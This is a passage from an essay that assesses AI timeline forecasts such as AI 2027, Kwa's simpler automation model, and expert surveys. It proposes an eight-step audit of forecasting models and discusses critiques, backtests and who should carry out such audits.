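Another risk is counting the same evidence more than once. In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6's result raised the starting horizon in Kokotajlo's extrapolation and helped shorten the assumed doubling time. Kokotajlo also lowered the threshold, the horizon required for the job, from three years to one because Opus 4.6 was impressive. That change can be legitimate, because what a system with a 12-hour horizon can do is evidence of how long a horizon the job needs. But if Opus 4.6 seemed impressive mainly because of its long horizon, the same result moved the forecast date three times.

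### Surveys, crowds and arguments for a slowdown

Forecasters who don't extrapolate trends have also revised their dates. The last column compares each new forecast with the time that would have been left under the old one.

| Forecast | Earlier date | Later date | Change in remaining wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI researchers, high-level machine intelligence | 2060 (2022 survey) | 2047 (2023 survey) | 35% shorter |
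| AI researchers, full automation of labour | 2164 (2022 survey) | 2116 (2023 survey) | 34% shorter |
| Metaculus users, strong AGI | July 2031 (January 2025) | November 2033 (January 2026) | 42% longer |
| Kokotajlo, Automated Coder | Late 2029 (December 2025) | November 2027 (August 2026) | About 60% shorter |
| Lifland, Automated Coder | Early 2032 (December 2025) | January 2030 (August 2026) | About 40% shorter |

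The survey forecasts changed most in calendar years, but Kokotajlo's changed most relative to the time remaining. Lifland's changed about as much as the surveyed researchers' on that second measure. None of these methods looks stable enough to be used as a reference for judging the others.

It is harder to tell whether changes in survey forecasts reflect learning, because the respondents change and most do not explain their answers. Sarma and colleagues add that question wording alone can shift the median by 10 to 15 years, about as much as the median for machine intelligence moved between the two surveys. They consider the general shift toward earlier dates a stronger signal because it appears in surveys, prediction markets and compute models. But agreement among these methods strengthens the signal only to the extent that they are independent, and people using all of them had followed the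 same series of new AI systems. During 2025, forecasts on the website Metaculus also shifted in the opposite direction, toward later dates, by more than two years.

According to 80,000 Hours, many analysts came to expect slower AI progress in 2026 and 2027 because of how recent gains had been achieved. Reasoning models had caused great excitement at the start of 2025, but it became clear during the year that their gains in mathematics and coding did not carry over well to messier work such as booking a flight. More than two-thirds of the improvement seemed to come from using more computing time per answer, and companies did not have enough chips to keep multiplying it. Reinforcement learning also looked extremely inefficient.

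That forecast was based on causes, as critics of trend extrapolation often ask, but it has done badly so far because progress sped up in 2026 instead. 80,000 Hours had been unsure about the argument, noting that whenever one way of improving AI gave diminishing returns, companies had found another. An update in February 2026 reported that opinion had swung back and was probably overshooting again. A forecaster who ignored the debate and extended the previous year's trend would have done better than one who followed prevailing opinion in either half of 2025.

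Short-range forecasting surveys are easier to assess because the outcomes are soon known. 80,000 Hours describes one from the beginning of 2025, whose participants tended to expect AGI early. Their predictions of benchmark scores a year ahead were about right on average, with errors in both directions. They expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to grow about 2.5-fold to $16 billion, but it grew nearly fivefold to $30 billion.

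The revenue result fits poorly with a common criticism of AI forecasts, that benchmark scores rise quickly while usefulness lags behind. Participants forecast benchmark scores accurately on average but underestimated how much customers would pay. However, revenue is an imperfect measure of usefulness, and the benchmark average doesn't show how often outcomes fell outside the participants' ranges, because large errors in opposite directions can cancel out.

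It may soon be possible to test expert forecasts directly against trend extrapolation. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert predicted that an AI would first succeed at 80% of eight-hour software tasks in 2030, while METR's trend implied late 2026 or early 2027. These dates are far enough apart that measuring this ability on comparable tasks, whether by METR or someone else, would clearly favour one forecast.

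### What a few overlapping results can establish

Chollet's guess for ARC-AGI-3, Greenblatt's estimate of how much AI would speed up research, and the August version of the AI Futures Model also proved too cautious in 2026.

These misses can't show how often forecasts fail, because they drew attention for being surprising and the list leaves out forecasts that quietly came true. They also largely reflect the same event, a burst of progress in 2026. If progress had stalled that year, a similar list would probably have shown that forecasters were too bold. In 2025, the Metaculus users who moved their date later thought they had been.

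Testing whether a forecaster's stated ranges are accurate requires many separate outcomes. Suppose a forecaster's 80% ranges contain the outcome only half the time. Over ten independent questions, eight or more outcomes would fall inside the ranges about 5% of the time, so ten questions would usually reveal an error that large. Distinguishing ranges that contain 70% of outcomes from ranges that contain 80% takes about 140 independent questions. AI forecasters have far fewer, and a dozen benchmark scores from the same year may provide only as much evidence as two or three independent outcomes.

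Even a short record of past forecasts can be enough to rule out a specific claim. The seven-month doubling time was wrong as a forecast for the year after its publication, even with a generous allowance for measurement error. Reviewing past forecasts can also uncover mistakes in a model, such as the coding error in AI 2027's simulation.

The record of earlier forecasts cannot yet be used to test the arrival threshold. Jurkovic used a threshold of 1.5 months and Lifland used one of 10 years. If both had assumed a four-month doubling time, they would have made the same predictions for February 2026 and earned the same scores, even though their dates for the superhuman coder would have been more than two years apart.

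## What a fair audit would examine

A forecaster's record can't yet test the arrival threshold, so anyone judging a forecast before its date has to check how the forecaster produced it.

### Eight checks, in order

| Step | Evidence needed | Result that would count against the forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. State the event and its conditions | A definition that two people would apply the same way, and the assumptions about policy and funding | Two fair readings of the event give dates years apart |
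| 2. Rerun the code | The code and every input | The date differs from the published one, or the program produces impossible values along the way |
| 3. Check the measurement | The raw data, and tasks held back from the fitting | A reasonable reanalysis moves the starting level or growth rate outside the stated error |
| 4. Vary the threshold, curve and data window | Alternatives that fit the past about as well | The date moves by more than the published range |
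| 5. Replace fixed inputs with ranges | A plausible range for each input, and which inputs tend to be wrong together | The range of dates becomes much wider |
| 6. Backtest | Data up to a past date, and the outcomes since | Outcomes fall outside the ranges more often than they should |
| 7. Compare with a simpler model | A model with fewer inputs and the same target | The dates differ, and the forecaster has no evidence for the feature that causes the difference |
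| 8. Check the public summary | Headlines, charts and captions beside the model's output | A reader of the summary would get a different date, or think the model fits better than it does |

The order of the first few checks matters most. An auditor can't tell whether two dates disagree without knowing what event each refers to, so that check comes first. Rerunning the code comes before the sensitivity tests because varying the inputs of a faulty program mostly shows the effects of the fault. AI 2027's speed-up formula had such a fault. titotal also suspected that the simulation started from the computer's current date, in which case running it a week later would give a different forecast.

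Public code is only useful if outsiders can run it. Epoch's *Full Takeoff Model*, the code for Davidson's 2023 model, includes instructions for copying a spreadsheet of inputs, editing it and running the simulation with one command. It also includes a warning that the code needs cleaning up and that its authors don't recommend looking at it yet.

Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis of METR's data is a good example of the third step. They also suggest publishing two more charts alongside any chart of time horizons. One plots each task's estimated difficulty for AI against the time it takes people, so a reader can see where a tenfold increase in time means little extra difficulty. The other shows an AI's predicted success rate at every task length, not only at the length where the rate falls to 50%.

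In the fourth step, the auditor should change assumptions together as well as one at a time. titotal drew six curves through METR's 2025 data and read off when each reached the two thresholds. Someone could defend each curve as a fit if allowed to argue for ignoring certain points.

| Curve | Jurkovic's threshold (1.5 months) | Lifland's threshold (10 years) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
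| AI 2027's superexponential curve, with AI's help on research | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| Exponential at the pace of 2024–2025 | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Gently accelerating curve fitted to all the data | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth that levels off at 10 hours | Never | Never |

The choice of threshold makes no difference on the fastest curve but a four-year difference on METR's, so an auditor who tested it on only one of them would misjudge its importance. titotal endorsed none of the six curves. The two fastest have since failed, because METR's highest estimate of an 80% horizon in May 2026 was about three hours.

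Comparing the forecast with a simpler model partly tests whether the extra detail is worth having. titotal's rule is that modelers must justify added complexity, since each added input is another chance to fit noise or to introduce the desired answer unnoticed. If a simple model gives the same date, the detail may still be useful for other questions, but it adds little support for the date.

### A chart that did not come from the model

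The last step produced one of the angrier disputes about AI 2027. The scenario's website showed a curve rising through METR's measurements to a superhuman coder in March 2027. Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, later shared versions of the graph with new OpenAI models added. Alexander said the new results supported one of their predictions. Kokotajlo said they were consistent with the forecast but warned that it was far too early to tell.

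titotal searched the published code for the curve and found no trace of it. Lifland confirmed that the timelines model had not produced it and that the group had intended only a rough illustration. The first version also put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15 and left out GPT-2 and GPT-3. The forecasters said that those two horizons were too short to be meaningful, but they had kept GPT-3.5, at 8 seconds, while dropping GPT-3, at 2 seconds. Including the two oldest systems made the fit look worse.

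Months later the group found another mistake. According to the caption, each doubling of the horizon would get 15% easier, but the code made each doubling of the horizon's *logarithm* 15% easier. The forecasters apologised and added real simulation runs to the chart. They maintained that titotal had exaggerated the problem, because the illustrative curve was higher in 2025 than the model's central path. Compared with that lower path, the new OpenAI results would have looked like even stronger evidence of fast progress.

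That defence is reasonable for the new results. None of these errors changed the forecast date either, since nothing was calculated from the chart. But readers also used the chart to judge how well the model matched history, and there the error favoured the forecasters. The curve shown followed past data closely, while the model's actual superexponential version fitted it badly until the forecasters repaired the code.

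### Kwa's model of February 2026

Kwa set out a much smaller model in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. The work took about 15 hours, and the code is public. The model has two equations:

`dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)`

`f = σ(v × ln(C × S / E))`

S is the efficiency of AI software, C is compute, and their product is effective compute. L is the number of human researchers and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. The function σ is the same S-curve that other forecasters fit to benchmark scores.

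The top equation gives how fast software improves. People work only on tasks that AI can't do, so when AI can do half the tasks, each remaining task gets twice as many people. The exponents α and ζ set how much extra people and extra compute help, and a higher β means that improvements get harder to find sooner. The other equation uses effective compute to calculate f, the share of tasks AI can do. E is the level of effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v sets how quickly the share rises from there. Better software raises f, which frees people to work on the remaining tasks, so software improves faster.

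| Input | Value or range |
| --- | --- |
| Growth of software efficiency in January 2026 | 5-fold a year |
| Share of tasks automated in January 2026 | 25% to 50% |
| Slowness of automation, 1/v | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| Combined returns to people and compute, α + ζ | 0.8 to 1 |
| People's share of those returns | 12% to 35% |
| Difficulty of finding improvements, β | 0.3 to 1 |
| Human researchers | Double yearly until 2029, then grow 10% a year |
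| Compute | Grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then slows from 2-fold in 2030 to 1.25-fold in 2058 |

Kwa calls these values educated guesses, taken from other timeline models and from asking around. Raising automation from 50% to 73% takes a 4.5-fold increase in effective compute if 1/v is 1.5, and a 67-fold increase if it is 4.2.

A reader can check the date roughly by hand. Going from 37.5% automation, the middle of the starting range, to 99% raises the log-odds by 5.1. Each one-unit rise in log-odds requires the natural logarithm of effective compute to rise by 2.85, so effective compute has to grow about two-million-fold. At the starting pace of 13-fold a year, that takes 5.7 years and gives September 2031. Solving both equations step by step with every input at its midpoint gives a later date, about the start of 2033, because the growth of compute and staff slows after 2029. This is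 close to Kwa's published median of late 2032, so the equations and inputs lead to the published date.

### Where the model leans

Kwa deliberately made three assumptions that push the date later: software efficiency never grows superexponentially, the share of research tasks that AI automates approaches 100% but never reaches it, and AI can't make up for an unautomated task by doing more of the others. Under the third assumption, the tasks left to people always limit overall progress.

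Kwa points out one assumption that pushes the other way. In Kwa's version, enough compute can always make up for a shortage of researchers, whereas in the AI Futures Model the shortage eventually limits what extra compute can achieve. Kwa also assumes that once AI can do a task, it does it far faster than people, while in the AI Futures Model it is at first only somewhat faster. This assumption seems to push the same way, though Kwa doesn't list it as doing so.

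Because automation never reaches 100%, the model has no natural endpoint, and the forecast date depends heavily on the choice of 99%. The dates below come from the same midpoint calculation.

| Share of research tasks automated | People per remaining task, relative to no automation | Date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 10 times | Early 2029 |
| 95% | 20 times | Spring 2030 |
| 99% | 100 times | Start of 2033 |
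| 99.9% | 1,000 times | 2037 |

Going from 90% to 99% takes about four years, and so does going from 99% to 99.9%. Nobody can count research tasks precisely enough to tell 99% from 99.9%. Someone who thinks transformative AI needs only 90% could accept every equation here and expect it in 2029.

In Kwa's sensitivity analysis, the two inputs that matter most are β and the slowness of automation, 1/v. Raising β to 0.9 moves the median to 2034, and raising 1/v to 3.6 moves it to 2036. In the midpoint calculation, the full range of 1/v gives dates from early 2029 to about 2038. David Rein, another METR researcher, would start the range of 1/v at 2.1 instead of 1.5. Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hits a wall or someone deliberately slows it. This conclusion is too strong, because Kwa's own range for 1/v extends above 3.6,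 the value at which the median reaches 2036.

At the fifth step, an auditor would find three inputs with no range: the starting growth of software, the number of researchers and the path of compute. Kwa names the measurement of algorithmic progress as one of the two main uncertainties, but lowering the starting growth of software from fivefold to threefold delays the midpoint date by only four or five months, because slower progress now leaves more of the easy improvements for later. The compute path matters much more. If compute grew only 1.3-fold a year from 2029, roughly what falling prices alone would provide, the date would move to about 2037.

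### Can anyone backtest it?

Kwa thinks a backtest is probably not feasible because the model's main effect is the automation of AI research, which hardly existed before 2025. This is a sound reason not to test the model on past data, but events since February 2026 have begun to test its forecasts.

With midpoint inputs, the model projects that AI could do 48% of research tasks by July 2026, which is like having 1.9 times as many researchers. That month, Kwa estimated from Anthropic's code output that AI was making its researchers about 2.5 times as fast. The model was probably further behind than the difference between these figures, because one researcher working 2.5 times as fast is usually worth more than 2.5 researchers, who have to coordinate. Starting the model from 50% automation, the top of Kwa's range, would have closed most of the gap.

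The November evidence is harder to reconcile with the model. With midpoint inputs, automation makes software research only about 1.2 times as fast by October 2026, and the growth of software efficiency gradually slows. METR estimated that the pace of progress at Anthropic had doubled, mostly because of AI. The most favourable values for the relevant inputs raise the model's figure to about 1.7. That is still low, because the doubling was in overall progress, including the part from compute, which had not sped up. Kwa built the model to err on the late side, and so far it appears to, though one company is a narrow test. If the faster pace lasted, the hand calculation's 5.7 years would fall to just under three.

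Kwa also suggested better ways to measure automation, including trials, staff surveys and records of people working with coding agents. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used such records. An AI judge estimated how long the work would have taken people. Its estimates were usually within a factor of two or three of human estimates and correlated fairly closely with them (0.83 on a logarithmic scale). But that check used 34 samples and did not separately test whether the judge could distinguish successful work from failed work.

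### Eight inputs or thirty-three

| Step | Kwa's model | AI Futures Model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Event and conditions | Open: no agreed way to count 99% of tasks | Mostly passes: the milestone has a definition, and since August 2026 the group has stated its conditions |
| Rerun | Passes: a public notebook, and equations that give the stated date | Mostly passes: readers can change the inputs on a website |
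| Measurement | Open: the automated share is a guess | Open: time horizons, coding uplift and revenue each have known faults |
| Threshold, curve, data | Fails: one input moves the date by nine years | Fails: one input moves it by about twenty |
| Ranges | Partly passes: compute has a single path | Mostly passes: most inputs have ranges, and forecasters widen the result by hand |
| Backtest | Open: early evidence suggests it is too slow | Open: the August version gave the later speed-up at Anthropic a chance below 4% |
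| Simpler model | Passes: a hand calculation comes within about a year | Mostly passes: Kwa's version gives a similar date |
| Public summary | Passes, with small slips | Passes: the group separates model output from personal forecasts |

The slips in Kwa's summary are minor. The median is late 2032 in the introduction and mid-2032 in a later passage. The top of the range for software gains is ten-million-fold in one place and a hundred-million-fold in another.

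Kwa takes the similar dates as a sign that the larger model's conclusions still hold when the model is simplified. They do to some extent, but Kwa borrowed the structure and several inputs from that model, so the agreement isn't independent. The larger model also simulates how fast AI would improve after coding is automated, which Kwa's can't do. For this it treats research judgement as a separate skill from coding, which takes about six more inputs. An auditor who is interested only in the date of automation can ignore those inputs but shouldn't count them as needless complexity.

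The disagreement is mainly about uncertainty. The larger model's date depends heavily on whether time-horizon doublings get easier, so Kwa left time horizons out and started from how much AI helps researchers. One reader answered that the wide range of dates might be correct, and that leaving a source of uncertainty out of a model doesn't resolve it. Kwa replied that better data on how much AI helps researchers would make the uncertain step unnecessary, and that modellers shouldn't artificially widen a range to match their overall uncertainty. A member of the AI Futures Project still thought Kwa's model gave an implausibly high probability to 99% automation before 2040, and Kwa agreed that the model's range was narrower than Kwa's own.

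Kwa is right about the remedy, but the data weren't good enough in February 2026. The uplifts of 1.04 to 1.2 in METR's second trial were below Kwa's starting range of 1.33 to 2, though METR thought its own figures were too low. Kwa had replaced a wide uncertainty about time horizons with a narrower one about uplift, but didn't yet have the measurements to justify narrowing it.

### What critics owe forecasters

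An auditor should state how many months correcting each flaw moves the forecast date, and in which direction, because a list of flaws is not much use without their sizes. titotal's critique follows the order of the write-up it examines, and titotal warns readers that it does not rank the problems by severity. Someone skimming it could easily give the missing uncertainty about the starting horizon, which hardly affects the date, the same weight as the fixed rate at which doublings speed up. Similarly, in Kwa's model, the use of a single value for software growth looks like a worse flaw than the use of a single path for compute, but it affects the date far less. If correcting five flaws moves a date two years later and correcting three others moves it two years earlier, the forecast is less reliable than it seemed but not biased.

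A fair audit would also list mistakes separately from judgements, so that a critic's opinion isn't presented as a finding. AI 2027's speed-up formula was a mistake, because it was not the one Lifland intended. The 10% rule for doublings was a judgement. titotal thought the evidence for it was weak, while Lifland later decided superexponential growth deserved more weight than the forecasters had originally given it.

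Forecasters deserve credit for honestly disclosing the limits of their forecasts, as Kwa did in stating that the exact dates deserve little weight because little thought had gone into the inputs. Such disclosures do not make the dates any less uncertain.

Critics make mistakes as well. titotal accused the AI 2027 write-up of leaving out an input, then found out it was in a table and withdrew the charge with an apology. titotal had also shown Lifland the draft and shared the code behind the critique's graphs. Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, praises all of this but objects to the word "bad" in the critique's title, because many people would read only the title. The AI researcher Neel Nanda defended the title because titotal wanted to tell a wide audience that the model didn't deserve its prestige. A harsh verdict is fair if the measured effects support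 it. The corrections moved the model's median by more than two years, which is serious, but 2027 remained a real possibility.

Mowshowitz's more important complaint is about forecasts that nobody audits. Most claims about the future of AI, including confident claims that little will change, would fail at the second step because there is nothing to rerun. Uncertainty about a trend makes slower progress more likely, but also much faster progress. A forecaster who expects a plateau should have to explain where it will come and why, and titotal admits that the 10-hour ceiling in the last of the six curves was arbitrary.

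Forecasts of slow progress can fail backtests too. Sarma and colleagues describe an experiment from 2021 to 2023 in which Jacob Steinhardt collected predictions of benchmark scores. AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, both underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more. The superforecasters' predictions were still too low in the second year, when the AI experts' predictions had improved.

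### Whether to act on a weak model

titotal did not object to people building rough models. The objection was to people "taking shoddy toy models seriously and basing life decisions on them". A physicist would want a strong theoretical justification or a good match with existing data before relying on a model, and titotal found neither in AI 2027. titotal recommends plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty and advises against actions that would backfire badly if the forecast were wrong.

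The forecasters replied that people can't avoid having a view on timelines. Someone deciding whether to start law school, for example, would pay for years before earning anything from the degree. Ignoring AI because the forecasts are speculative, they argued, means assuming that it is far away. They prefer intuition combined with a flawed model to intuition alone. They compare their scenario to the war games in which armies rehearse conflicts that nobody can predict.

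Another respondent, who works on AI governance, accepted titotal's technical criticisms but doubted that any plan is robust to every outcome. Someone preparing for advanced AI in three years may do best to take a government job now, while someone preparing for it in thirty may do best to build expertise slowly, and a compromise might suit neither case. The respondent also looked for life decisions people had made because of AI 2027 and found mostly moderate ones, such as saving less or delaying having children, which seemed defensible as a hedge.

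How much a model's weakness matters depends on the cost of acting on its forecast. Suppose a precaution costs a tenth of what it would save if a superhuman coder arrived by the end of 2027. It is worth taking whenever the chance is above 10%, so correcting the forecast from about 55% to 30% doesn't change the decision. If the precaution costs 40% of what it would save, the same correction reverses the decision. This makes titotal's warning most useful for expensive and irreversible choices. The forecasters' reply is most convincing for cheap ones, because even a model too imprecise to distinguish 30% from 55% can show that the chance isn't negligible.

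Sarma and colleagues similarly recommend that governments treat the forecasts as scenarios worth preparing for, as they would a crisis over Taiwan, and decide in advance which observations would make them change course. Two of their suggested triggers are AI that completes multi-week software projects without help and AI that does more than half of AI research. Planners need reliable measurements to know when either trigger has been reached, so someone else still has to carry out the auditor's third step.

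### Who should do the auditing

So far the auditors have mostly been volunteers. titotal wrote a critique nearly as long as the original write-up, in spare time, and only because AI 2027 had become too popular to ignore. The economist Tyler Cowen thought the critique vindicated the view that such work needs formal peer review. Mowshowitz answered that a detailed public critique followed by corrections *is* peer review. Blog readers found errors within months, but by then the site had attracted almost a million visitors. A forecast that influences a few officials without going viral may never get such a careful reader.

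The AI Futures Project offered a bounty for criticism and paid titotal and Peter Johnson $500 each. Bounties are a cheap way to find a wrong formula. They work less well for a doubtful threshold, because there is no agreed answer. The forecaster also decides which criticisms earn the money, and $500 is very little for weeks of skilled work. Hiring an auditor before publication, for a fee that doesn't depend on the verdict, would avoid most of these problems.

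Sarma and colleagues want this kind of audit to be permanent. They call for independent teams to replicate influential models such as Biological Anchors, build competing models with different structures, and keep a shared record of each model's assumptions. Other teams would try to construct cases in which a forecast fails. Sarma and colleagues would spread the work among universities, governments and non-profits in several countries, and keep it independent of the organisations whose futures the forecasts describe. They also propose forecasting tournaments on questions that resolve within six months to two years, which would supply some of the outcomes that backtests now lack.

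Their example of a conflict of interest is FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. OpenAI paid for its development and had access to most of the problems and solutions, but the contributing mathematicians learned of this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's results. They also disclose, as they should, that language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote most of the first draft of their own report, with people directing and checking the models. Kokotajlo and Cotra, whose forecasts the report assesses, were among those who gave feedback.

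Conflicts of interest can involve reputation as well as money. A group known for predicting fast progress risks its credibility if progress is slow, and Mowshowitz notes that titotal's other essays are mostly sceptical of AI and of the community that worries about it. Pairing auditors with opposite expectations may be more practical than searching for an auditor who has no expectations.

An independent auditor would need access to AI companies, which hold the best evidence on how much AI speeds up research. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests that a third party should survey staff and managers and that companies should standardise the questions. Kwa's July estimate shows why access matters. Kwa had only the public figures, but Anthropic's internal data could show how much of its extra code is merely wordier and how its researchers now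 divide their time. Other METR researchers disagreed with the estimate's assumptions and conclusion. Claude, an Anthropic model, had checked the mathematics, but no second person had.
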